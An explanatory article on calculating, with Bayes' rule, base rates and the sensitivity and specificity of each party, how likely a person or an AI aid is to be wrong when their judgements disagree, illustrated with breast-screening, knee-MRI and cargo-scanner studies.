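# When a Person and an AI Aid Disagree: Working Out Which One Is Probably Wrong

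## What does a disagreement between a person and an AI aid tell you?

Radiologists, pilots and cargo screeners often work with an aid, which is an AI program or a simpler device, such as an alarm, that gives its own answer on a case a person is also judging. When the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the person usually has to choose between them before anyone knows the truth. Given how often the person and the aid are each right, how common the condition in question is, and the fact that they disagree, one can calculate the probability that the aid is wrong.

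*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from the German breast-screening programme in which radiologists and an AI program disagreed. In the first, two radiologists independently cleared the mammogram of a 69-year-old woman. Transpara, a commercial AI program that read the same scans separately, gave hers the top risk score, 10 out of 10, and marked a region of the left breast, though that region scored only 64 against a cut-off of 60. The scan therefore went to a consensus conference, where the readers and a programme director settle doubtful cases. Further imaging followed, and pathologists confirmed an invasive lobular carcinoma. In the second case, Transpara gave the scan of a 65-year-old woman a risk score of 2, but one of the two radiologists thought it suspicious. She had a triple-negative cancer, an aggressive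 type.

Neither story helps much in judging the next disagreement, which requires counts. Adding Transpara as a third reader raised the number of scans sent to the conference from 1,403 to 2,264. The program had flagged the additional 861 scans, and both radiologists had cleared them. Ten of those 861 women had cancer, so the program was wrong in almost 99 of every 100 disagreements of this kind. The true rate may be slightly lower, because the researchers counted a scan as negative when the conference recommended no further work-up, and a few of the 851 may hide an undetected cancer. Yet the same program caught 102 of the study's 115 cancers, compared with 88 for the average radiologist.

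### The four possible outcomes

On any case the person is right or wrong and the aid is right or wrong, which makes four outcomes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build a formal account of human-AI decisions on this classification and apply it to data from seven clinical studies. In one of the seven, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first on their own and then with the answer of a simulated AI system in front of them. Their first, unaided answers sort into the four outcomes like this:

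| Outcome | Person | Aid | Do they disagree on a yes/no question? | Knee-scan judgements | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | no | 958 | 619 |
| Only the person right | right | wrong | yes | 223 | 144 |
| Only the aid right | wrong | right | yes | 284 | 183 |
| Both wrong | wrong | wrong | no | 83 | 54 |

When a person and an AI aid disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, because if both were right or both were wrong they would have given the same answer. In 1,000 knee-scan judgements, only the aid was wrong in 144 and only the person was wrong in 183. They therefore disagreed in 327 cases, which makes the disagreement rate, written d, about 33%. The aid was wrong in 44% of those disagreements.

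Research on a current language model found a similar pattern. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority answer of three human raters with the answer of Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, on 3,957 items of the sort that people must check when they oversee AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a factual claim is true. The humans alone were right on 12.7% of items and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so Sonnet was wrong on 45% of the items where exactly one side was right. In both studies the aid was slightly more accurate than the people, 80% against 76% on the knee scans and 65.3% against 62.5% on the oversight items, yet the people were right in well over two-fifths of the cases where exactly one side was right. Both sides were wrong on 22% of Shi and colleagues' items, and the yes/no argument needs care there because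 two parties can both be wrong and still disagree if a question allows more than two answers.

### The basic terms, in 1,000 cases

Accuracy is the share of cases that the person (p_H) or the aid (p_A) gets right. On the knee scans, the person was right in 763 of 1,000 judgements (619 plus 144) and the aid in 802 (619 plus 183).

Accuracy mixes two kinds of mistake, missing a condition that is there and reporting one that is not. To keep them apart one has to count the cases with the condition and the cases without it separately. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, do this for a mammogram with rounded figures:

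- Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. The base rate, written π, is the share of cases in which the condition is present, here 1%.
- Of the 10 women with cancer, the test flags 9. Sensitivity, written s, is the share of cases with the condition that a party correctly flags, here 90%.
- Of the 990 women without cancer, the test wrongly flags 89 and clears 901. Specificity, written t, is the share of cases without the condition that a party correctly clears, here 91%.

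The test gives the right result for 910 of every 1,000 women. Clearing every woman without examining her would be right for 990 of them, but it would find no cancer.

Now suppose the test flags a woman. Before the test, the probability that she had cancer was 1%; this is the prior, the probability of a claim before the evidence comes in. The test flags 98 women in all, 9 with cancer and 89 without. Her probability of having cancer is now 9 in 98, about 9%, and this is the posterior, the probability of the claim once one has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' rule is the general formula for getting from prior to posterior. For a flag from a test it reads

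posterior = (π × s) / (π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − t))

and with these figures (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09), which is again about 9%. The numerator is the share of women whom the test rightly flags and the denominator is the share whom it flags at all, so the formula does the same division as the counts.

There is a shorter way of writing the rule that makes the strength of a piece of evidence visible. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A flag has a probability of 90% if the woman has cancer and 9% if she does not, so its likelihood ratio is 10. Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not, and *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview for clinicians, gives Bayes' rule in that form:

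posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The woman's prior odds of cancer are 10 to 990. Multiplying by 10 gives 100 to 990, and 100 out of 1,090 is again about 9%. She probably has no cancer, even though the flag is fairly strong evidence.

The prior can differ from the base rate of the whole population. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide to using these figures in the clinic, gives the example of glaucoma in south India, where about 2.5% of people over 40 have the common open-angle form. That is the prior for a patient of that age at a general eye clinic before anyone has taken a history or done an examination. Anything the doctor learns from either will raise or lower it.

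Even doctors often go wrong at this step. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* recounts a study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely colon cancer was after a positive screening test, given the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The answers ran from 1% to 99%, and the correct answer was about 5%. When another 24 physicians got the same information as counts, 16 answered correctly. Feufel and colleagues tested 577 final-year medical students, of whom 68% solved a problem stated in counts and 36% solved one stated in probabilities. One problem was about a choir and the other about mushrooms, so some of that gap may come from differences between the problems. But a meta-analysis of 35 articles, which Feufel and colleagues cite, also found that counts help.

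### Disagreement as evidence

Bayes' rule works for claims about the aid as well as claims about the patient. Here the claim is that the aid is wrong on this case, and the evidence is that the person gave the other answer. The knee-scan table contains all the numbers needed for the calculation.

The aid was wrong in 198 of 1,000 judgements (144 plus 54), so the prior probability that it is wrong is about 20%. The person disagreed with it in 144 of those 198 cases (73%) and in 183 of the 802 cases where it was right (23%). The likelihood ratio of a disagreement is therefore about 3.2. Multiplying the prior odds of 198 to 802 by 3.2 gives odds of about 0.79 to 1, which is a 44% probability that the aid is wrong when the two disagree, the same figure as before.

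The disagreement raises the chance that the aid is wrong from 20% to 44%, and the chance that the person is wrong from 24% to 56%. If the two had agreed, the aid's chance of being wrong would have fallen to 8%, since it was wrong in only 54 of the 673 judgements on which they gave the same answer. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the two chances must add up to 100%. A disagreement is therefore a reason to trust both less, even when one has the better record.

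### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The aid's overall error rate is measured over its whole record. The probability that the aid is wrong on this case, given that the person disagrees, depends on only a small part of that record, the cases where the two disagreed. What to do about the disagreement depends on the consequences. The numbers that answer these three questions can be very different.

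Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, attributes much of the friction between the people who build detection systems and the people who use them to this kind of confusion. In her invented example, an air-cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It catches 90 of the 100 and gives false alarms on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The developer looks at how the scanner handles threats and harmless items, and sees 90% detection and 5% false alarms. The operator needs to know whether the item that set off an alarm is a threat, and sees that 500 of the 590 alarms are false. Both are right, but an operator who took the 5% false-alarm rate to mean that each alarm was 95% reliable would be badly mistaken, because only about 15% of the alarms are for real threats.

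The breast-screening study shows the same gap, but here the evidence also includes a person's contrary opinion. Transpara flagged 1,223 scans, of which 102 showed cancer, and it missed 13 cancers, so by the study's count it was wrong on about 7% of all scans. It was wrong on about 99% of the scans that it flagged and two radiologists had cleared. Most of the difference arises because few women who attend screening have cancer.

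That 99% also doesn't apply to AI in mammography generally, because the probability that an aid is wrong in a disagreement depends on the aid, its threshold and the people it disagrees with. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a different program, Vara MG, at 12 German sites. When a radiologist cleared a scan that Vara rated highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. So at least 9% of the alerts were right, against 1% of Transpara's lone flags. Two differences between the settings would produce such a gap. Vara's alert covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, whereas Transpara gave its top score to 8%, and Vara contradicted one radiologist,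 whereas Transpara contradicted two.

Even an exact posterior doesn't settle what to do about a disagreement. A lone Transpara flag is wrong 99 times in 100, but when the screening team sent every scan with such a flag to the conference, the number of cancers they found rose from 105 to 115. They also had 861 more scans to discuss and called back 149 more women for tests, most of whom had no cancer. Whether finding ten more cancers justifies this depends on how much harm a missed cancer does and how much a needless recall does, and neither is in the calculation. Cazares draws a similar lesson for cargo, which is to keep the scanner and send every item that sets it off through a second, more expensive one.

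Across ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people and the AI disagreed on about 33% of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right, but people switched to its answer in only 34% of those cases.

### Where the analysis comes from

The study of people working with imperfect alarms is older than modern AI. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, trace it to Pollack and Madans in 1964. They credit the first detailed analysis to Sorkin and Woods (1985), whose *Systems with Human Monitors* treated the operator of a cockpit or power plant and the automated alarm as two noisy detectors watching the same process. Rigorous philosophical work on disagreement came later, in the 21st century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Much of that debate has been about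 whether you should become much less confident when you learn that an equally well-placed person disagrees with you. *More Hope for Conciliationism* lists defenders of the view that you should.

Most of the arithmetic comes from medical statistics, where researchers have long had to combine two imperfect tests on one patient. Hui and Walter's method, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains, assumes that once one knows whether the patient has the disease, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The tutorial describes the assumption as hard to justify unless the tests rest on different biology, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* also calls it strong. The assumption is useful because it makes two separate track records enough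 to fill in the four-outcome table, even if nobody has ever checked the person and the aid on the same cases.

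## How likely is the aid to be wrong if the two make their mistakes independently?

Suppose a person is right on 80% of cases and an aid on 90%, and nobody has ever checked the two on the same cases. If their mistakes are independent, the aid is right on 90% of the cases the person gets right and on 90% of the cases the person gets wrong. That is enough to fill in the four outcomes for 1,000 cases:

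| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

On a yes/no question, the person and the aid disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the aid is wrong in 80 cases and only the person is wrong in 180, so the aid is wrong in 80 of the 260 disagreements, or 30.8%.

### The formula and its odds form

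The same steps work for any pair of accuracies. The person is right and the aid wrong in a share p_H(1 − p_A) of cases, and the reverse happens in a share p_A(1 − p_H). Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives

P(aid wrong | disagreement) = p_H(1 − p_A) / [p_H(1 − p_A) + p_A(1 − p_H)]

where the vertical bar means "given". For the example this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), again 30.8%.

The denominator is the disagreement rate, d. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) derive the same expression in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* because they think people lose trust in an AI model that often contradicts them when they feel sure. They show that each point the aid gains in accuracy lowers d by only 2p_H − 1 points. If the person is right 80% of the time, improving the aid's accuracy from 90% to 95% lowers d from 26% to 23%. Even a perfect aid would disagree with the person in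 20% of cases, because the person is wrong that often.

Dividing one share by the other, instead of by their sum, gives the odds that the aid is wrong:

odds that the aid is wrong = [p_H / (1 − p_H)] ÷ [p_A / (1 − p_A)]

When the two disagree, the odds that the aid is wrong are the person's odds of being right divided by the aid's. The person's odds are 4 to 1 and the aid's are 9 to 1, so the odds that the aid is wrong are 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13.

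The odds form shows how much evidence a disagreement provides. Before anyone knows the person's answer, the odds that the aid is wrong are 1 to 9. The person contradicts the aid in 80% of the cases where it is wrong and in 20% of the cases where it is right, so the likelihood ratio of a disagreement is 4. This ratio equals the person's odds of being right and doesn't depend on the aid's accuracy. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would have odds of 1 to 1, so their disagreement would leave the aid's chance of being wrong at 10%.

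Mathematicians worked this out for witnesses in court more than two centuries ago. Prevost and Lhuilier's 1797 *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage*, building on Lambert, gave the ratio of probabilities when some witnesses affirm a fact and others deny it. Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his 1820 treatise on probability, considered two witnesses who see a numbered ticket drawn from an urn and report different numbers. If the urn holds only two tickets, his formula for the probability that the first witness is right is the one above, with truthfulness in place of accuracy. If the witnesses are equally truthful, that probability is one half.

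### Why the aid can still be the better bet

In the example, the disagreement triples the chance that the aid is wrong, from 10% to 30.8%. It also raises the chance that the person is wrong from 20% to 69.2%. Tripling a small probability can leave it well below one half, and one half is the line that matters if the two kinds of mistake are equally costly. The odds form puts the crossing point exactly where the two accuracies are equal. These are the results for a few other pairs:

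| Person's accuracy | Aid's accuracy | They disagree in | Aid wrong overall | Aid wrong when they disagree | Aid wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 26% | 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 95% | 32% | 5% | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 80% | 23% | 20% | 82.6% | 1.3% |

In the third row, the disagreement more than doubles the chance that the aid is wrong, but the aid is still right nearly nine times out of ten. In the last row, a very good judge disagrees with a mediocre aid, and the aid is probably wrong.

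If the two track records are the only information available, the most accurate policy is to follow the better party in every disagreement. The other party's answer should then affect how confident one is, but never which answer one chooses. Doing better requires some way to tell when the better party is likely to be wrong. Campagner and colleagues state that, when the aid is more accurate than the person and nobody departs from an answer both gave, the person can do better than the aid alone only if the aid is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrides it. The radiologists in their knee-scan study did not meet this condition. They kept their own answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the aid, and the aid was wrong in only 202 of those 440, or 46%. Their final answers were right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the aid alone.

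If a second person also disagrees with the aid, the aid can become more likely to be wrong than right, because the odds multiply. Suppose the second person is also right 80% of the time and independent of the first. The odds that the aid is wrong are then 4 × 4 to 9, a probability of 64%. If the two people were each right only 70% of the time, the odds would be about 5.4 to 9, or 38%, and the aid would still probably be right.

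Berend and Kontorovich (2013) give the general rule in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* and credit it to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). Each judge's vote gets a weight equal to the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right, and the side with the larger total wins. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) contains a recent proof of the rule.

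*Beyond AI advice* tested an arrangement of this kind, in which a second person broke the tie whenever the first disagreed with the AI. Overall, this arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's answer as advice. The AI was right 77% of the time, and when it was right, the second person tended to choose its answer. When the AI was wrong, however, the arrangement was about 17 percentage points less accurate than people working without AI advice. One likely reason is that people's independent choices in those cases resembled the AI's, so the first person would often have agreed with the wrong answer, leaving no tie to break.

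### When the two agree

The person and the aid agree in 740 of the 1,000 cases, and both are wrong in 20 of them. The chance that the aid is wrong therefore falls from 10% to 2.7% when the person gives the same answer. In symbols,

P(aid wrong | agreement) = (1 − p_H)(1 − p_A) / [(1 − p_H)(1 − p_A) + p_H p_A]

When the two agree, we multiply their odds instead of dividing them, so the odds that the shared answer is right are 4 × 9, or 36 to 1. Laplace gives the same formula for two witnesses who tell the same story.

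Of the aid's 100 mistakes, 80 lead to a disagreement. In the other 20 cases the person makes the same mistake, and someone who sees only the two answers can't tell these cases from the 720 in which both are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI advisers, and adds that advisers with similar weaknesses are unanimously wrong more often than they would be if their mistakes were independent. The 2.7% is therefore probably too low when the person and the aid find the same cases hard.

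### When nobody knows the accuracies exactly

Prevost and Lhuilier admitted that their rule was hard to use because a judge can almost never determine how truthful a witness is. They thought judges tacitly sort witnesses into rough classes instead. An aid's accuracy has usually been measured, but there may be little record of how accurate the person working with it is.

A person who was right in 16 of 20 checked cases has an 80% record, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.92 (the usual 95% interval). Suppose the aid's accuracy is firmly established at 0.9. If the person's true accuracy is 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1), the probability that the aid is wrong in a disagreement is 14%. If it is 0.92 (odds of 11.5 to 1), the probability is 56%, so 20 checked cases are too few to show which of the two to side with. With 80 right out of 100, the plausible range narrows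 to roughly 0.71 to 0.87, which puts the probability between about 21% and 42%, so the aid is more likely to be right across the whole range.

Someone who has to decide now still needs one number, and Berend and Kontorovich show how to get it from the person's record of right and wrong answers. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before anyone checked, they add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record and take the odds from the new totals. A record of 16 right and 4 wrong becomes 17 and 5, so the odds are 3.4 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the probability that the aid is wrong becomes 27%. This method averages over all the accuracies the person might have, weighting each by how well it fits the record.

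The adjustment matters most for short records. If a person was right in all five checked cases, the raw figures give infinite odds that they are right, so any aid that contradicted them would be certain to be wrong. With the two imaginary answers, the odds are 6 to 1, and an aid that is right 90% of the time has a 40% chance of being wrong when it disagrees with them. Berend and Kontorovich compared the methods by simulating five experts with randomly drawn accuracies. On average, weighting by the raw records took about 60 checked cases per expert to do better than a cruder rule that weighted each expert by how far their record exceeded 50%. Weighting by the adjusted records did better than both at every sample size.

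Uncertainty about the aid's accuracy matters too, especially if the aid is supposed to be nearly perfect. If the person is right 80% of the time and the aid 99% of the time, the aid is wrong in 3.9% of their disagreements. If the aid's published accuracy is one percentage point too high and it is really right 98% of the time, it is wrong in 7.5% of them, almost twice the share.

### What has to be true for the formula to hold

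The question must have only two possible answers. With three or more, the person and the aid can disagree and both be wrong, and Amin and colleagues note that the two accuracies alone then no longer determine the disagreement rate. The rate also depends on which wrong answers each tends to give and how often they choose the same one.

The person and the aid must also answer separately. The 80% in the example is the person's accuracy without help, which may change once they have seen the aid's answer. Laplace noticed this problem with witnesses. If two witnesses say the same ticket was drawn from a great many, they are very probably right, because two liars would be unlikely to pick the same one. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they could have heard each other. In all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the clinicians gave their own answer first.

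A person and an aid who answer separately can still tend to be wrong on the same cases, so the formula also needs conditional independence. Amin and colleagues find this plausible for cases that people find easy, where human mistakes are mostly random slips. They expect it to fail if the person and the aid both have trouble with, for example, the same group of patients or the same flaw in an image.

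The counts from the seven clinical studies allow a rough check of the formula. One can put each study's two accuracies into it and compare the result with the actual share of disagreements in which the aid was wrong. In six of the studies the two figures differ by at most three percentage points, and for the knee scans both are 44%. In the seventh, on heartbeat recordings, the formula gives 38% and the actual share was 32%.

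That is a good result for such a simple formula, but it doesn't show that the errors were independent. In the heartbeat study, the clinicians and the aid disagreed in 30% of cases, but they would have disagreed in 46% if their errors had been independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* treats such a shortfall as a sign of dependence, provided one has allowed for some questions being easier than others. The formula can still work despite some dependence because shared mistakes reduce both the cases in which only the aid is wrong and those in which only the person is.

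A single accuracy for each party also leaves out the details of the particular case. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* traces the use of a single number for each witness back to Condorcet. It reports that many late 19th-century thinkers, including Venn, gave up on the probabilistic analysis of testimony because such a number could not account for these details. When a person contradicts an aid, the details include the reason the person gives.

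Finally, each party must be as accurate on cases with the condition as on cases without it. Even then, 30.8% is an average over disagreements in which only the aid reports the condition and those in which only the person does. The chance that the aid is wrong is the same for both kinds only if the condition is present in half of all cases. Laplace placed the same restriction on his formula for agreeing witnesses, which he said applies only when a fact and its contrary are equally probable to begin with. Berend and Kontorovich also assume an even split, but they consider this a minor simplification because the true proportion is easy to estimate from data. In breast screening that proportion is below 1%, so someone who applied the 30.8% to a scan that only the aid had flagged would trust the aid far too much.

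## How does the rarity of the thing being looked for change the answer?

Of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America, three or four are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. When a condition is that rare, it matters a great deal whether the person or the AI reported it, so the calculation needs each one's sensitivity and specificity instead of a single accuracy figure.

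Suppose the aid flags 90% of the cases with the condition and clears 90% of those without it (s_A = 0.9, t_A = 0.9). The person flags 80% of the cases with the condition and clears 95% of the others (s_H = 0.8, t_H = 0.95). The base rate is 1%, and the two still make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Out of 100,000 cases, 1,000 have the condition. The aid flags 900 of these, and the person clears a fifth of the 900, which leaves 180 that only the aid finds. The aid also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 cases without the condition, and the person clears 95% of those, or 9,405. The other rows of the table come from the same steps:

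| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the case | 720 | 495 | 1,215 | 59.3% |
| Only the aid flags it | 180 | 9,405 | 9,585 | 1.9% |
| Only the person flags it | 80 | 4,455 | 4,535 | 1.8% |
| Both clear it | 20 | 84,645 | 84,665 | 0.02% |

When only the aid flags a case, it is wrong in 9,405 of 9,585 cases, or 98.1%. When only the person flags a case, the aid's all-clear is wrong in 80 of 4,535 cases, or 1.8%.

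In symbols, the probability that the condition is present when the aid flags a case and the person clears it is

P(condition | aid yes, person no) = π s_A(1 − s_H) / [π s_A(1 − s_H) + (1 − π)(1 − t_A) t_H]

and when the aid clears it and the person flags it,

P(condition | aid no, person yes) = π(1 − s_A) s_H / [π(1 − s_A) s_H + (1 − π) t_A(1 − t_H)]

Both results come from applying Bayes' rule again, with a pair of answers as the evidence instead of a single flag. In the first situation, the aid is wrong if the condition is absent, so its chance of being wrong is one minus the result. In the second, the aid is wrong if the condition is present, so its chance of being wrong is the result itself.

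The aid is right in 90% of all cases and the person in 94.85%, so the formula with single accuracies gives a 67.2% chance that the aid is wrong when they disagree. That is exactly the average over the 14,120 disagreements in the table, but it is far from the chance for any one of them, which is either 98.1% or 1.8%.

### Why a lone alarm is usually false

These numbers come from the odds form of Bayes' rule. A flag from the aid multiplies the odds of the condition by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), and an all-clear from the person multiplies them by about 0.21 (0.2 divided by 0.95), for a combined factor of 1.9. If the person raises the alarm and the aid gives the all-clear, the combined factor is 1.8. In both cases the two answers nearly cancel, so the probability of the condition ends up close to where it began. If it began at 1%, it ends just below 2%.

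At other base rates, the same two parties give these results:

| Base rate | Aid wrong when only the aid flags | Aid wrong when only the person flags | Condition present when both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.7% | 36.6% |
| 1% | 98.1% | 1.8% | 59.3% |
| 10% | 82.6% | 16.5% | 94.1% |
| 35% | 49.5% | 48.9% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 34.5% | 64.0% | 99.3% |

For this pair, whoever cleared the case is probably right if the base rate is below about 34%, and whoever flagged it is probably right if the base rate is above about 36%. Siding with the same party in every disagreement makes sense only between those two rates. Someone who knows the base rate and which party flagged the case can therefore make fewer mistakes than someone who always follows the party with the higher overall accuracy. At a 1% base rate, the person alone would make 5,150 mistakes in 100,000 cases and the aid alone would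 make 10,000. Accepting an alarm only when both raise it would cut the total to 775.

At a 1% base rate, even an aid improved to 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be wrong in 83% of the cases where it raises an alarm and the person does not. To be right in half of those cases while keeping its original 90% sensitivity, the aid would have to give a false alarm on no more than about one in 520 of the cases without the condition.

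The aid's lone alarms are mostly false, but that doesn't make it the worse judge. The person's lone alarms are false 98.2% of the time, slightly more often than the aid's, and the person finds 800 of the 1,000 cases with the condition while the aid finds 900. Lone alarms are also a poor sample of either party's work because they leave out the alarms that both raised, which include four-fifths of the cases the aid correctly flags. The lone alarms contain only a small number of real cases, mixed in with false alarms from the 99,000 healthy cases.

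A 98% failure rate is not reason enough to ignore the alarms. The rule that cuts mistakes to 775 misses 280 of the 1,000 cases with the condition, while the person alone misses 200. Checking every alarm that only the aid raises would mean about 52 needless checks for each case found.

### Figures from an enriched test set

Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of positive cases than ordinary work does. In a test set where half the cases are positive, 90% of the example aid's alarms would be right, as would 65.5% of those the person contradicted. If the aid worked exactly the same way in routine use with a 1% base rate, 8.3% of its alarms would be right, and 1.9% of the contradicted ones.

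The same shift appears in hospital data. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of AI programs that look for bleeding in the skull, reports that 49.6% to 60.8% of alarms were right among unselected emergency patients. The share was higher among high-risk patients, such as those with serious injuries, of whom 35% to 37% had a bleed. All-clears were right more than 94% of the time in every group.

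An aid that reports probabilities has the same problem. If its 90% scores were right nine times in ten on a half-positive test set, then at a 1% base rate a score of 90% should mean about 8%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that medical image analysis research has paid little attention to this effect. Someone who knows both base rates can correct a score by converting it to odds, dividing by the odds of the condition in the test set, and multiplying by its odds in routine use. For the lone alarm, 65.5% is odds of 1.9 to 1. The condition's odds were 1 to 1 in the test set and are 1 to 99 in routine use, so the corrected odds are 1.9 to 99, or 1.9%. A cut-off chosen on the test set will also usually need to change.

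This correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a study of AI and prostate biopsies, states the standard view that prevalence affects a test's predictive values but not its sensitivity or specificity. That assumption is reasonable for a program that applies one cut-off to every image, as long as the sick and healthy cases are of the same kind as before, but it is often wrong for people.

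Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases they read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, but they think motivation is an unlikely explanation because the radiologists believed the clinic cases were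 real patients.

The more cancers a person misses, the more likely the aid's lone alarms are to be right. For the example aid, a lone alarm multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.5 if we use the laboratory figures for the person, and by about 3.4 if we use the clinic figures. At a 1% base rate, the alarm would be right 1.5% of the time with the laboratory figures and 3.3% with the clinic figures, so it would usually be false in either case.

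The effect on alarms that only the person raises can be much larger. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared the original screening decisions on 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with those of radiologists who reread the scans as a set. In the original screening, radiologists caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The rereaders caught 81% and cleared 67%. Some of the change may have had other causes, since the rereaders were different people and could not see earlier images or the women's biopsy history.

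Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also report how Insight MMG, a commercial AI program, performed on the same scans. It caught 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. Suppose a radiologist recalls a woman whom the program cleared. Assume a base rate of 0.4% and that the radiologist and the program make mistakes independently. With the rereaders' figures, she has about a 0.3% chance of having cancer, which is below the base rate because the recall does not fully offset the program's all-clear. With the figures from the original screening, her chance is about 4.8%. This second estimate is rough because it relies on only six false recalls, but it is about 15 times the first. Most of the gap comes from specificity, because a recall is much weaker evidence from a radiologist who recalls a third of healthy women than from one who recalls fewer than 2%.

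A person who becomes more cautious when a condition is rare has already partly allowed for the base rate. Putting π into the formula does not count it twice if the person's sensitivity and specificity were measured at that same base rate, because those two figures already reflect the caution. Combining figures from a laboratory with a different base rate with the clinic's π gives a misleading result, because the person reads cases differently in the clinic.

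Even when the target stays equally rare in the work itself, a person's rates of misses and false alarms can change with the mix of cases on which they recently got feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Users looked for cancerous white blood cells, which appeared in one in five of the images to be labelled. They also saw practice images with known answers. The experiment varied how many of these were positive, and whether users answered yes or no or gave a probability. When half of the practice images were positive instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered.

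Adding more people does not reliably fix this problem. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students were told that 10% of the cells in a block were cancerous. On average, the students missed 51.1% of those cells. A majority vote of seven students missed more, because when each voter is more likely than not to miss a cell, the vote is more likely to miss it as the group grows.

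### Base-rate neglect

People who know how sensitive an aid is but pay too little attention to how rare the condition is will overestimate the chance that the aid's alarm is right. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, dates the classic demonstrations to Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 prediction studies and notes that in 1996 Koehler disputed that the error is universal.

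Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that over-reliance on AI is a form of this error. A user may treat the condition and its absence as equally likely before seeing the aid's answer, or may confuse the probability of an alarm given the condition with the probability of the condition given an alarm. In the example, a user who assumed a 50% base rate would think the aid's lone alarm had a 65.5% chance of being right, when the true figure is 1.9%. A user who mistook the aid's 90% sensitivity for that chance would be further off. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest an interface, which they had not yet tested, that asks for the user's own estimate first, then shows the aid's answer and its reliability, and then calculates the posterior, with a slider for changing the prior.

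von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested a related idea on 46 people without medical training. The participants read lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI program's answer. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants saw two programs, one that the researchers had trained on equal numbers of each disease and one that they had trained mostly on dengue cases. Before any advice, people chose dengue less often than a cold, so they did not ignore its rarity, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. The advice of the dengue-heavy program doubled the odds that they would choose dengue, compared with the effect of the other program's advice. They also chose dengue more often as the session went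 on, even before they saw the advice for a new case.

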